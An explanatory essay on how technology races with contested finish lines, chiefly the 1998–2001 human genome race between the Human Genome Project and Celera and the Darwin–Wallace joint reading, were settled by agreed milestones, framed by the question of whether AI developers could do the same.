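# How technology races with disputed finish lines have been settled by agreed milestones, and whether AI developers could do the same

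## Races, prizes and disputed finish lines

In a technology race, two or more rivals work toward the same achievement, and each expects to gain more by reaching it first. The rivals may be companies, laboratories, governments or individual scientists. Some races end with a winner everyone accepts, while others end in a dispute over what the achievement was. In a few, the rivals or their backers reached an agreement instead. In the best-known case, the two projects competing to sequence the human genome made a joint announcement in June 2000 and shared the credit for a first survey of it.

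Interest in agreed milestones has grown because politicians and technology companies now speak of a race in artificial intelligence (AI), and some researchers think the hurry is dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that humanity could lose control of the technology altogether in an AI arms race. If rival developers could agree on what counts as winning, or on how far to go, they might hurry less. Earlier races offer some evidence on whether this works.

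### The parts of a race

The prize is whatever the winner gets, such as money, a patent, a military advantage or a name in the textbooks. The incentive to race depends on the prize spread, which is the difference between what the winner gets and what the loser gets. Two teams that would each collect a million dollars no matter who finished first have a reason to finish but no reason to beat each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries to build superintelligent AI and puts the winner's advantage on a scale from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

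Racing pressure is the incentive to go faster, or take more risk, than one would if no rival could get there first. It grows with the prize spread. If skipping a month of checks raises a team's chance of winning by ten percentage points, skipping them is worth a tenth of the prize spread to that team, and halving the spread would halve that incentive. Teams also have other reasons to hurry. A laboratory with a promising drug has patients waiting whether or not a competitor exists, and no agreement between competitors would remove that reason.

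The finish line is the achievement that participants and onlookers treat as winning. In a hundred-metre sprint, the organisers fix the distance in advance, every runner knows it, and a camera settles close calls. Few technology races have a finish line this clear. In many of them it is contested, meaning that rivals disagree about what it is and each can claim to have won. Disputes are most likely when an achievement can be measured in several ways, such as how much of a job a team has done and how well it has done it, and a team can lead on one measure while trailing on another. Each team then has good reason to argue that the measure it leads on is the one that counts.

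Some writers would not call such a contest a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025; AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work) argues that a race has a clearly defined goal, so there is no such thing as a GDP race. On this view, the only plausible goal in AI is a system powerful enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the contest between the United States and China as having "no clear prize or finish line", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticised the US government for treating it as though it had one finish line and one winner. Writers at Lawfare, a website on national security law, add that the word "race" leads most readers to assume a finish line.

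That is a fair point about the word, but people can hurry toward a finish line that does not exist. The pressure to race depends on what rivals believe they will lose by coming second, whether or not they are right. So it is more useful to call any contest a race if the rivals act as though it has a finish line.

A negotiated milestone is one way to deal with a disputed finish line. It is an achievement that rivals, or a body they accept, agree to recognise, with stated consequences for credit, money or conduct. Without these consequences, the agreement produces only an announcement.

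### Why being first matters so much in science

Many of the best-documented races took place in science, where the prize is mostly credit. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists had fought so often and so bitterly, for some three centuries, over who discovered a thing first. He did not think vanity was enough to explain it, because modest people got into these fights too, as did friends and bystanders who stood to gain nothing. He traced the fights to how scientists are rewarded. A scientist who publishes a finding gives it away, since anyone may use it without a fee, and keeps only other people's acknowledgement of who found it. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) opens with Merton's line that property in science is "whittled down to just this one". Because scientists are expected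 to produce original work, a researcher who reaches a result after someone else has published it may seem to have nothing left to offer.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured how much the second team loses in races with a clear finish line. They studied structural biology, where a project has one right answer, the three-dimensional shape of a particular protein or other large molecule. Journals require authors to upload that shape to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the entry hidden until about the time the paper appears, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever separate teams had each deposited the same structure before a competitor's became public, and they treated the team whose structure was released first as the winner. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. Losing ("scooped") papers received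 21 percent fewer citations than winning ones and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. These races were far from winner-takes-all, since the loser still received 44 percent of the pair's citations.

Scientists in the field expect a much larger penalty for losing. The 822 whom Hill and Stein surveyed predicted that the loser would get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, or about 29 percent of the total. They also put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 percent, compared with 3 percent in the archive's data. So much of the pressure seems to come from overestimating the risk and the penalty, though the measured figures come from one field, and only from races in which both teams had already completed their work.

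Still, in companion work Hill and Stein found that competition to publish first leads scientists to rush and lowers the quality of their work. They could judge even unpublished projects because the archive displays quality measures for every protein, as Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school. But a strong reward for priority also motivates people to work hard on difficult problems and make their results public. An agreement that completely removed the pressure to be first might also reduce that motivation.

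### Darwin and Wallace

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace's theory of natural selection is an early and friendly case of rivals sharing priority. Darwin had described the theory in a private sketch in 1842 and a longer essay in 1844. In the spring of 1858 he was more than halfway through a very long book on it, and in May he told his friend the botanist Joseph Hooker that he was "in no sort of hurry". Then Wallace, a naturalist working in the Moluccas, in what is now Indonesia, sent him an essay containing the same theory. "So all my originality, whatever it may amount to, will be smashed," Darwin wrote in a letter dated 18 June to the geologist Charles Lyell, who had warned him that this might happen.

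Neither man had published, and each had a claim to have won. Darwin had the idea first and could prove it with a manuscript that Hooker had read years before. Wallace had reached it independently, and his essay was ready to go to a journal while Darwin's book was still unfinished. A week later, in a second letter *To Charles Lyell*, Darwin asked whether he could honourably publish now that Wallace had sent him an outline, and said he would rather burn his whole book than have anyone think he had behaved in "a paltry spirit".

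Lyell and Hooker decided the matter for Darwin by sending extracts from his manuscripts and the whole of Wallace's essay to the Linnean Society, a London society of naturalists, which heard them together on 1 July 1858. In the covering letter, *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society*, they wrote that both men could "fairly claim the merit of being original thinkers". They arranged the papers by date, which put Darwin first, and explained that they were "not solely considering the relative claims to priority" but the interests of science generally.

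Wallace had not agreed to this arrangement. Hooker and Lyell told the society that both authors had "unreservedly placed their papers in our hands", but Wallace had said nothing about publication and learned of the reading only afterwards. The two referees were friends of Darwin. They also took two wrong dates from Darwin's notes, putting his first sketch in 1839 and a letter to the American botanist Asa Gray a month too late. Neither error changed who came first, because Wallace had written his essay only that February.

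Wallace was pleased anyway. In an October letter from the Moluccas, *From Alfred Russel Wallace to J. D. Hooker*, he called himself "a favoured party", because the usual practice was to give all the merit to the first discoverer and little or none to someone who reached the same result independently "a few years or a few hours later". Merton made the same observation a century later. The joint reading spared Wallace from losing the credit by narrowing the prize spread described above.

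The settlement did not slow anyone down. Hardly anyone noticed the papers at first. According to the Linnean Society's *160th anniversary of the presentation of "On the tendency of Species to form Varieties"* (2018), the meeting passed without much discussion, and the following May the society's president looked back on a year without striking discoveries. Darwin sped up. He felt he should publish a fuller statement, partly because the extracts read at the meeting had not been written for print, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin in letters, 1858-1859*. He began a short "abstract" that summer and finished the last proofs 13 months and 10 days later. It appeared in November 1859 as *On the Origin of Species*. Wallace's letter probably did more than the settlement to make Darwin hurry, but the settlement did not require either man to wait, and it left open the larger prize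 of making the case in full.

### Five things an agreement can fix

Lyell and Hooker divided a prize. Rivals, or those acting for them, can also agree on the criterion for finishing, the date or place of the finish, what each side must disclose along the way, or a limit on what each may build. Agreements often combine several of these terms, which do not all affect the pressure to race in the same way.

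An agreed criterion defines what counts as finishing. Physicists and chemists with competing claims to new heavy elements, for instance, came to rely on a neutral panel to judge them. A criterion fixed in advance removes the reward for a hasty claim that doesn't meet it. However, it doesn't change the gap between the prizes for winning and losing, and it can even make competitors race harder by giving them a clear finish line.

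Some races have no set finish line. The two companies that built the first American transcontinental railroad in the 1860s worked toward each other and earned public subsidies by the mile, so each had a reason to keep building until someone set a meeting point. Fixing an end date or place removes at least the incentive to race beyond it.

Dividing the prize directly narrows the gap between the rewards for first and second place. Hill and Stein write that if the two share rewards evenly, there is no reason to compete to publish first. Some scientific journals have taken a small step in this direction by offering a grace period in which they still consider scooped papers. The idea also has some theoretical support. In the simulated scientific community of *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, rewarding priority pushed researchers toward smaller and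 less reliable studies, and larger rewards for second place reduced the damage. The drawback is that the prize is meant to encourage effort, and a team sure of half the reward may do less than half the work.

Disclosure rules govern what rivals make public while they are still working. The public laboratories in the genome race, for example, agreed to put their sequence data online as they produced it. Sharing data can keep two teams from duplicating work and lets each see how far the other has got. This may reassure a team that had overestimated its rival's progress or alarm one that had underestimated it. Competition makes such rules hard to agree on. Structural biologists, whose field Hill and Stein describe as unusually secretive, settled on sharing their data only at publication.

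A ceiling limits how much each rival may build, rather than setting a line to be crossed first. The naval powers that signed the Washington treaty of 1922 agreed on a ceiling for battleships. Ceilings suit open-ended contests such as arms races, where each side builds because the other does and no single achievement would end the contest. Their persistent weakness is substitution, in which rivals shift effort from what the agreement limits to what it doesn't. A navy that may not build more battleships, for example, can build more cruisers.

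### Telling a change of pace from a change of story

The test for each of these agreements is whether it changed what the rivals did while they were still working, or only how people told the story afterwards. A settlement reached after the work is over cannot have slowed it. Such a settlement can still end a feud or, as the joint reading of 1858 did, give a second discoverer fair credit, but it is weak evidence that agreements make races safer.

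A late settlement can still affect how people behave earlier if they expect it. A biologist who knows that a journal will consider a scooped paper has less to fear while the experiment is running, and so less reason to cut it short. Wallace had no such assurance, and his gratitude suggests that he would have expected to get almost nothing under the ordinary custom. A one-off act of generosity may divide a prize the same way a standing rule would, but only the rule gives anyone a reason to behave differently beforehand. Even a rule works only to the extent that the racers know about it and believe it, as the structural biologists' exaggerated fears suggest.

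To judge whether an agreement has eased the pressure to race, schedules, budgets, checks carried out and ships left unbuilt are better evidence than joint statements, but even they can mislead. A rival that slowed down after an agreement may have run out of money, and one that kept its pace might have gone faster without the agreement. A slowdown in the activity an agreement covers also does not show that the pressure has fallen if the same people and money have moved to something the agreement does not cover.

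## How rival teams came to measure the human genome differently

The human genome is about three billion letters of DNA, each one of four chemical bases (A, C, G or T). Sequencing the genome means working out the order of those letters. At the end of the 1990s, two teams were doing this. The Human Genome Project (HGP), a public effort, began in 1990 with a 15-year, $3 billion plan and came to include laboratories in six countries. The geneticist Craig Venter launched Celera Genomics, an American company, in 1998 to sequence the genome in three years. The teams used different methods, which produced different kinds of partial result, and by early 2000 each could cite a figure that seemed to put it ahead.

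### Reading DNA in fragments

The sequencing machines of the time produced "reads" of about 500 to 750 letters, while even a small human chromosome has tens of millions. Both teams therefore used shotgun sequencing. They took many copies of a long piece of DNA, broke them at random points, read the fragments, and had a computer search for places where the end of one read matched the beginning of another. *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, a review of the field, compares this to a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces are matched by their letters. Joining the reads is called assembly, and so is the resulting sequence. An unbroken run of assembled letters is called a contig.

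The difficulty is that about half of human DNA consists of sequences that occur in many places, compared with about 2 percent in a typical bacterium, according to John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre, the HGP's main British laboratory. A read from one of these repeats may match many others elsewhere in the genome, just as a piece of plain blue sky seems to fit in many places in a jigsaw. In *Rivals* (2002), a chapter of his memoir, Sulston says that the only sure way around this was to know in advance where each fragment came from.

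Scientists in the Human Genome Project (HGP) cut the genome into overlapping pieces of around 170,000 letters and copied each piece inside bacteria to make identical "clones". They worked out where on the chromosomes each clone belonged before breaking up and sequencing the clones one at a time. Because they assembled each clone separately, a mistake in assembly could scramble part of one clone but could not join two distant parts of the genome.

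Celera skipped the map and used the whole-genome shotgun method, which broke up the entire genome at once and reassembled it by computer. To get across the repeats, Celera read both ends of fragments of known length, about 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 letters. If the two ends fell in different contigs, the fragment's length showed roughly how far apart the contigs were, even if nobody had read the letters in between. A chain of contigs linked in this way is called a scaffold, and the sizes of its gaps are roughly known.

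Scientists had argued about this method before Celera existed. In 1998 Venter predicted that reading the genome ten times over would leave fewer than 5,000 contigs, with tiny gaps between them. Maynard Olson, who ran a genome centre at the University of Washington, expected more than 100,000 separate pieces, far too many to place on the chromosomes. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who all ran HGP laboratories, also doubted in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002) that the method saved much, since mapping and preparing the clones made up only about a tenth of the cost of sequencing.

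In *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001), Venter, Adams and colleagues at Celera reply that researchers worldwide had sequenced less than 5 percent of the genome by early 1998, which put the HGP's 2005 target in doubt. They first tried their own method on the fruit fly, sequencing the accessible parts of its genome, about 120 million letters, and found that they could put the contigs in the right order with much less data than they had planned to collect.

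### Draft and finished sequence

The Human Genome Project set out two standards for its own work in *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000), a press release from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American side. A working draft was an assembly of overlapping fragments that covered about 90 percent of the genome, with some gaps and ambiguities. A finished sequence had no gaps and at most one error in 10,000 letters.

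Gane Ka-Shu Wong, who worked in Olson's centre during the race, explains the scientific reason for the accuracy figure in *Earth BioGenome Project* (2025). Two people's DNA differs at about one letter in 1,000, so if errors are ten times rarer than that, most of the differences between two sequences will be real.

Even "no gaps", the strictest standard used during the race, depended on an agreed list of exceptions. The HGP left out the highly repetitive regions, about a tenth of the genome, because nobody could clone them reliably. In December 1999 it published chromosome 22 as its first finished human chromosome, without the short arm and with eleven gaps in the long one. Scientists did not produce a human genome sequence that covered every chromosome from end to end until 2022, so the possible finish lines were decades apart.

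### How Celera's launch changed the public target

The HGP's leaders learned of Venter's company in May 1998, days before their annual meeting at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Perkin-Elmer, whose subsidiary made the sequencers that almost every genome laboratory used, was investing at least $300 million. Venter's company would get 230 machines of a new type and planned to produce 100 million letters of raw sequence a day, which Sulston thought could equal or exceed the output of the rest of the world. Venter suggested that the HGP leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse instead.

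The HGP stood to lose its funding as well as the credit. Nicholas Wade wrote in The New York Times that Congress might ask why it should keep paying if Celera was going to finish first. The Wellcome Trust, the British charity that funded the Sanger Centre, responded within days by increasing the share of the genome that the centre would sequence from a sixth to a third. But the centre had applied for that money before it heard about Celera, so the race does not explain all of the increase.

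The larger change came in February 1999, when the leaders of the five biggest centres met in Houston. Francis Collins, who directed NHGRI, proposed producing a working draft of the whole genome in little more than a year. Robert Waterston, who ran the centre at Washington University in St. Louis, feared this would backfire. The existing approach had finished about 15 percent of the sequence, and he thought it could finish about half by the end of 2000. In *Playing Politics*, a later chapter of the memoir, Sulston (2002) recalls siding with Collins, arguing that biologists could use unfinished sequence and that publishing it quickly would stop anyone from patenting the sequence itself. By the end of the day the group had divided up the chromosomes.

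In March the HGP announced that the draft would be ready in spring 2000, while Celera was still aiming for 2001. Wade wrote that the new date could let the public side "claim some measure of victory", and Venter said it had "nothing to do with reality". Sulston and Waterston had argued for a draft without success in 1994 and 1995, and the HGP adopted the idea only once it had a rival. It now had a goal of its own choosing that it might reach before Celera.

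Celera lowered its target too. It had planned to read the genome ten times over and release assembled data every three months. Venter and colleagues write that they cut this to about five times, added the HGP's published data to their own, and dropped the quarterly releases because they would have no interim assemblies to report. They attribute these changes to their success with the fruit fly and to the "dramatic changes in the public genome effort" after Celera's launch. They concede that the result was less finished than the fly genome. They also write that the HGP had turned to a product "of lower quality and completeness", but on a faster schedule. Each team had moved toward a quicker, rougher result, partly in response to the other.

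### What 90 percent meant in January 2000

By late 1999 both teams had announced, within a month of each other, that they had sequenced a billion letters. Smaglik reported in *A Billion Base Pairs, Times Two* that it was still hard to say who was ahead. On 10 January 2000, Celera announced that it had sequenced 90 percent of the human genome.

Coverage is the average number of times a team has read each letter. If a genome has G letters and a team collects N reads of L letters each, the coverage c is NL/G. Because the reads fall at random, the team reads some letters several times and misses others. The chance that any one read misses a particular letter is about 1 − L/G, so the chance that all N reads miss it is about (1 − L/G)^N. For a large genome, this is very close to e^(−c), where e is about 2.718. The expected share of letters read at least once is therefore about 1 − e^(−c).

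| Coverage | Expected share of letters read at least once | Letters still unread, out of 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1.1 billion |
| 1.75 | 83% | 520 million |
| 4 | 98.2% | 55 million |
| 5.11 | 99.4% | 18 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 136,000 |

These are ideal figures. Some stretches of DNA are hard to clone, so real projects miss more than the formula predicts.

Celera's coverage in January was 1.75, according to Sulston. At that coverage, the formula gives 83 percent of the genome read. Celera's own figure was 81 percent, which left 19 percent unread. The HGP had by then put about half of the genome into its public database, so on average it would have read about half of what Celera had missed, or 9.5 percent of the genome. Together, the two projects' data would have covered about 90 percent.

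Celera's claim was probably right, as Sulston accepted, but it was much weaker than the HGP's definition of a working draft, which used the same number. The HGP's definition required 90 percent of the genome to be in mapped clones, each read about four times and partly assembled. Celera's 90 percent was the share of letters that either team had read at least once, whether or not anyone knew where they belonged. Waterston and colleagues later showed how little can be assembled from such low coverage. They cut the finished sequence of chromosome 22 into simulated reads at random and ran them through an assembly program. With twofold coverage, which should include 86 percent of the letters, half of the sequence ended up in contigs shorter than about 2,000 letters. With fivefold coverage, that length rose to 11,000 letters.

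Sulston said that the HGP had half of the genome well represented and mapped, and that a further 40 percent could be found in Celera's scattered reads. He was not a neutral judge, and outsiders could check only what he said about the HGP's data. Travis noted in *Firm nears completion of human genome* that Celera had neither made its data public nor sent them to a journal.

Investors responded to Celera's progress announcements without waiting for a paper. Its shares had traded at around $40 the previous autumn. By Sulston's account, they went from $186 to $258 on the January announcement, and a share issue at the start of March raised almost $1 billion. A company that can raise that much on a progress report has a strong reason to choose the measure that makes its progress look best. The HGP had a similar reason to promote its own milestones, because it had to justify its budget to Congress.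 Sulston admits that when the chromosome 22 sequence came out he compared the project with the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, and that people mocked the HGP for it.

### Eleven times over

On 6 April 2000, the day Venter was to testify before a congressional subcommittee, Celera announced that it had finished sequencing one person's genome. In its press release, the company cited elevenfold coverage. By the formula above, reading each letter an average of eleven times would leave about 50,000 of the three billion unread. Many reporters concluded that Celera had won.

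The figure measured clone coverage, which counts the full length of each fragment whose ends have been read. Celera's reads averaged 543 letters, and two reads of that length, one from each end of a 10,000-letter fragment, add 1,086 letters to sequence coverage. Clone coverage counts all 10,000, including the nearly 9,000 in the middle that nobody has read, so it is about nine times higher. With a 50,000-letter fragment, it is 46 times higher.

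Celera's own paper gives both measures, and they support Sulston. When the company stopped sequencing in June 2000, its clone coverage was 38.68-fold and its sequence coverage was 5.11-fold. The person who supplied most of the DNA accounted for 14.67 of the clone coverage and only 3.61 of the sequence coverage. The elevenfold figure from two months earlier therefore cannot have been a count of the letters Celera had read.

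Clone coverage is a useful measure of how well the paired ends will link contigs into scaffolds. Celera also acknowledged that assembly was still to come. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2000), Venter said that the company would now use its computers to put the genome in order. He called the sequencing "the key milestone". Tim Hubbard of the Sanger Centre told The Independent that it was like shredding an encyclopaedia and reading the scraps (Connor, *Gene tycoon has 3bn letters of DNA*, 2000). Both descriptions were accurate, but the two men disagreed about whether the hard part was reading the letters or ordering them, and each man's team was further along with the part he thought mattered more.

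Collins tried to settle the point at a scientific meeting in Vancouver a day or two later. He told the audience that "for at least two years" they should not take at face value any claim that someone had finished the human genome. Celera's shares fell, his department then declared that he had said nothing critical of the company, and he stopped commenting on Celera in public. Talks about combining the two efforts had also broken down by then, and no body that both sides accepted could rule on what counted as sequenced.

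### What the race gained and what it cost

Sequencing got faster. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000) gives fourteen months as the length of the draft phase, and by June 2000 the HGP had produced more than 60 percent of its sequence in the previous six months. Celera collected all its human data in about nine months, with roughly 65 production staff. The HGP released its finished sequence in 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

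It is harder to say how much of this came from the race. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* reports that some people credit Celera with the HGP finishing two years early, while others think it would have finished early anyway. The new machines would have sped up everyone's work, and they had been developed partly because the public laboratories wanted them. But the HGP was plainly responding to Celera when it decided to aim for a draft in spring 2000 and to put most of its money into a few centres. In May 1999, Collins told his international partners that Celera would surely call the genome complete within little more than a year, and that some in Congress wanted to shut the public project down.

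The faster schedule hurt those partners. The March 1999 announcement gave $81.6 million to three American centres and nothing to five others that had taken part in the pilot programmes. The German, French and Japanese groups learned of the new deadline along with everyone else. André Rosenthal, who led the German group in Jena, had fought his own government to get it to accept the HGP's data-release rules, and he complained that the announcement gave the impression "that [we're] not needed". The groups won back their parts of certain chromosomes that May, on condition that they kept up. Sixteen institutions contributed to the draft, but the five big centres produced about 82 percent of it.

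The centres within the alliance also put pressure on one another. Sulston writes that not all five cared about beating Celera, but as long as some did, the others had to match their pace or lose parts of the genome to them. Each centre reported its weekly output to the others in a Friday conference call. The Sanger Centre had to triple its production in less than a year while learning to use new machines. It was behind its targets for much of 1999, and its American colleagues let it know they were unimpressed.

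Finishing also slowed, at least for a time. In June 2000 the HGP had finished 24 percent of the sequence, and about half was near-finished or better. Waterston had hoped to finish half by the end of that year, so it seems likely that the draft took effort away from finishing. Wong, who heard many of the internal discussions, remembers that colleagues disagreed over whether to relax the original standards. Some saw the project as a cathedral that had to be built properly because there would be no second chance to pay for it. Others thought that "good enough" data would justify the money and that the rest could be fixed later with better technology. Wong thinks the second group has largely been proved right. The finished sequence did follow within three years, and the HGP's scientists had kept a map that made finishing practical. The same decision would have turned out much worse for a project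 that could not go back and repair the work it had rushed.

Celera's reliance on the public map and data caused a longer argument. Waterston and colleagues argued that Celera's paper was neither a real test of the whole-genome shotgun nor an independent sequence, because every assembly Celera had published included HGP data. Celera's scientists replied in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004), which describes an assembly they had made in 2001 from the company's own 27 million reads. The totals in the original papers were also hard to compare, because the HGP usually counted only known letters, while Celera usually counted the full length of its assembly, including about 250 million unknown letters in the gaps. When counted the same way, the two totals were within about 2 percent of each other.

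Perkin-Elmer made money from both sides of the race. Its new sequencers cost $300,000 each, and once Celera had them, the public centres wanted them too. The Sanger Centre ordered 30 at first, and the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts ordered 125. The division that made the sequencers reported sales of more than $1 billion in the year after Celera's launch. Tony White, Perkin-Elmer's chief executive, later told Forbes that by announcing Celera "we set off an arms race", and that everyone, including the government, had to buy new equipment from his company.

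## The joint announcement of June 2000 and what it settled

On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton stood between Francis Collins and Craig Venter at the White House and celebrated "the completion of the first survey of the entire human genome" (White House, 2000). The British prime minister, Tony Blair, joined them by video from London. The event was a joint declaration, in which rivals announce together that they have reached a milestone. Six months earlier, the two sides had tried and failed to agree on a much more ambitious plan to merge their data.

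### The talks that failed

Eric Lander, who ran the Whitehead Institute's sequencing centre, started the talks in October 1999 by approaching Richard Roberts, the chairman of Celera's scientific board (Wade, 2000, *Rivals in the Race to Decode Human DNA Agree to Cooperate*). By Sulston's account in *The Common Thread* (2002), Lander thought a collaboration was the only way to stop people from declaring Venter the clear winner. Lander drafted a plan in which the two sides would start merging their data in the spring or summer of 2000 and publish together by the end of the year. Anyone would be free to use the complete sequence.

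Four people from each side met on 29 December at Dulles airport, outside Washington. Collins led for the HGP, and Venter came with Tony White, the chief executive of Celera's parent company. White wanted to keep other companies from using the merged data commercially for three to five years. Collins would accept six months to a year at most. The Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble* put White's demand at five years, while the Sanger Centre's statement, *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000), put it at "up to four years". Celera also wanted rights over any later improvements by the HGP and over products such as DNA chips, which test thousands of genes at once. According to Sulston, it wanted the HGP to stop producing and releasing data as soon as the two sides had enough for a complete draft.

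White told the Los Angeles Times that a year of exclusive rights would be "pretty meaningless". Under the HGP's terms, a competitor could eventually have repackaged and sold the pooled data, and White did not see why his shareholders should pay for that. Roberts blamed the failure on the lack of a referee "who could have taken these guys by the scruff of the neck". A referee might have kept tempers down, but would still have had to decide whether the exclusive rights should last one year or three.

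In a merger, the teams could have divided the remaining sequencing, and if Celera had got its way, the public laboratories would have stopped early. The agreement they reached six months later neither divided the work nor ended the public effort early.

### A leaked letter and a fall in the markets

Collins spent two months trying to get Venter to return his calls. On 28 February 2000 the HGP's four negotiators sent Venter a confidential letter that listed their objections and gave him until 6 March to reply. Celera was selling new shares that week. The HGP's leaders expected the letter to become public but wanted to wait until the sale closed, so that nobody could accuse them of sabotaging it. The Wellcome Trust gave the letter to the press a day before the deadline.

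The leak backfired. The letter accused Celera of trying to establish a monopoly, but much of the coverage was about how it was released, which White called "slimy". Sulston told BBC radio that Celera's plan to combine the public data with its own and charge for the result was "a sort of con-job". Norton Zinder, a member of Celera's scientific board, arranged another meeting in March, but that broke down too. Zinder told Wade that Venter had offered the same deal in March that the HGP accepted in June. Ruth Kirschstein, the acting head of the National Institutes of Health, denied that he had.

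On 14 March the White House's *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2000) called for raw data on the human genome to be freely available to scientists. The statement had no legal force, and it explicitly supported patents on useful inventions. But after an early White House briefing, CBS radio reported that the two leaders had agreed to ban patents on individual genes. The Nasdaq biotechnology index fell more than 12 percent, CNNMoney (2000) reported. Celera's shares fell 19 percent that day and those of Incyte, another genomics company, fell 27 percent, according to Lewis's *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data*.

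In a transcript from International Information Programs, a US government information service, an official insists that the statement had "nothing to do with" the talks between the two sides. Sulston agrees that the timing was a coincidence, since the Wellcome Trust had been lobbying for the statement for more than a year. The statement still affected the talks. Time's *The Race Is Over* (2000) lists the fall in Celera's shares among the reasons Venter was ready to settle, along with the respect he had lost among other scientists.

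### Four meetings over pizza

Clinton was tired of the quarrel. He sent his science adviser, Neal Lane, a note that read "Fix it…make these guys work together". Sulston believes the White House was also thinking of that year's presidential election, because Republicans tended to back Celera and Democrats the public project, and a continuing fight could hurt Vice-President Al Gore.

In late April Collins telephoned Ari Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's part of the HGP, and asked for help. On 7 May Collins and Venter met over beer and pizza at Patrinos's house in Rockville, Maryland. Patrinos told reporters at a briefing that they met there three more times, the last in the week before the announcement (White House, 2000). He later told Time that he had never seen the two men as tense as at the first meeting. Venter would only talk in confidence, so Collins told his colleagues nothing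 for several weeks. Sulston and others at the Sanger Centre found out in early June.

The two men agreed to announce their results together, publish them at the same time in separate papers, and stop criticising each other in public. They also planned a joint conference after publication to compare their methods. Some of the deal was tacit. "It's understood that Craig won't say 'I won'," Zinder told Wade. The deal did not require either side to pool its data, change its access rules or alter how much DNA it planned to sequence. It left unresolved who could use the data and when, the question over which the December talks had failed.

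Wade explains persuasively why both sides accepted. Celera was about to declare that it had an effectively complete genome, many months before the HGP could. But it hoped to sell its data to university scientists, and a claim of victory over their colleagues might have put them off. The HGP could have attacked Celera's version as incomplete and declared its own victory later, perhaps as late as 2003. By sharing the announcement, the HGP avoided a public defeat and accepted Celera's timetable. The deal narrowed the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards in public credit, but not in money, since Celera still had a database to sell.

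### What the two teams had finished

Officials chose 26 June because both Clinton and Blair were free that day, and the state of the sequence had little to do with it. The HGP's leaders had meant to mark the draft quietly in June and save the celebration for September, when they expected to publish. Jim Kent, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had spent a month writing the program that put the HGP's pieces of sequence in order, and it first ran successfully four days before the ceremony.

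The HGP gave several figures that day, each for a different kind of progress:

| Measure of the HGP's progress, 26 June 2000 | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Covered by mapped, overlapping fragments | 97% |
| Target for the working draft | 90% |
| Sequenced, to varying standards | 85% (Washington) or 87% (London) |
| Near-finished or better | about 50% |
| Finished | 24% |

The HGP had passed its target when measured by the fragments it had mapped, but not by the letters it had read. Accounts of the sequenced share also differ. The press release from NHGRI, Collins's institute, put it at about 85 percent of the genome. At the White House, Collins said that the HGP had mapped 97 percent of the genome and sequenced "85 percent of this", which would be 82 percent of the whole. The Wellcome Sanger Institute had already announced 85 percent on 8 May, the day after the first meeting at Patrinos's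 house. NHGRI's later web page, *2000*, says that the June draft covered more than 90 percent.

In *The Common Thread* (2002), Sulston writes of the June 2000 announcement that "nobody was really ready to announce", that the HGP wrapped up what it had "in a nice way, and said it was done", and that "we were just a bunch of phonies". In a later chapter, he calls the event dishonest to the extent that both sides had to modify their definitions to call the draft complete.

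Celera's figure was more impressive but harder to check. Travis reports in *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* that Venter said the company's first assembly was about 3.12 billion letters long and spanned more than 99.9 percent of the genome. That span included the gaps between the pieces. Waterston and colleagues calculated that the version Celera published the following February had known letters for 91 percent of the part of the genome that the teams were trying to sequence, compared with 92 percent for the HGP's published version.

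Phil Green, a geneticist at the University of Washington, told Travis that the point the teams had chosen was "wholly arbitrary" and met none of the criteria for completion that scientists had previously agreed on. Green had opposed the idea of a draft since 1998, so his criticism was to be expected, but neither team claimed to have met those criteria. Collins and Venter both told the press that much work remained. The teams had agreed on the day of the announcement and its wording. The HGP announced a "working draft" and Celera a "first assembly", and the White House called the two together a "first survey".

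The joint announcement settled the public credit. Time called the race "officially a tie", even though its reporters thought Venter's project was well ahead. That October the American Society of Human Genetics divided an award for sequencing the genome between the two teams, although neither had published and Celera's data were still available only to those who paid. Reporters were less satisfied with the science. At the London press conference, after Jane Rogers of the Sanger Centre gave the figures of 97, 87 and 24 percent, a man from CNN asked, "So why didn't you wait until you'd finished?" The answer, which Walgate called "somewhat lame" in *Public or private?*, was that the HGP had always promised a draft by 2000.

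### How long the truce lasted

Collins and Venter had expected to publish that autumn, probably in the same issue of Science. But Science agreed to let Celera keep its sequence on the company's own website, under restrictions, instead of depositing it in the public databases as the journal normally required. Lander, Collins, Waterston and Sulston, who were organising the HGP's paper, objected. They waited to see the exact restrictions, consulted the other laboratories, and submitted the paper to Nature on 7 December.

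The teams kept their promise to publish simultaneously. Their papers appeared in the two journals in the same week of February 2001, and they held another joint press conference on the 12th. By then the HGP could say without stretching a definition that its draft covered more than 90 percent of the genome, the figure given in NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Publishes Sequence and Analysis* (2001).

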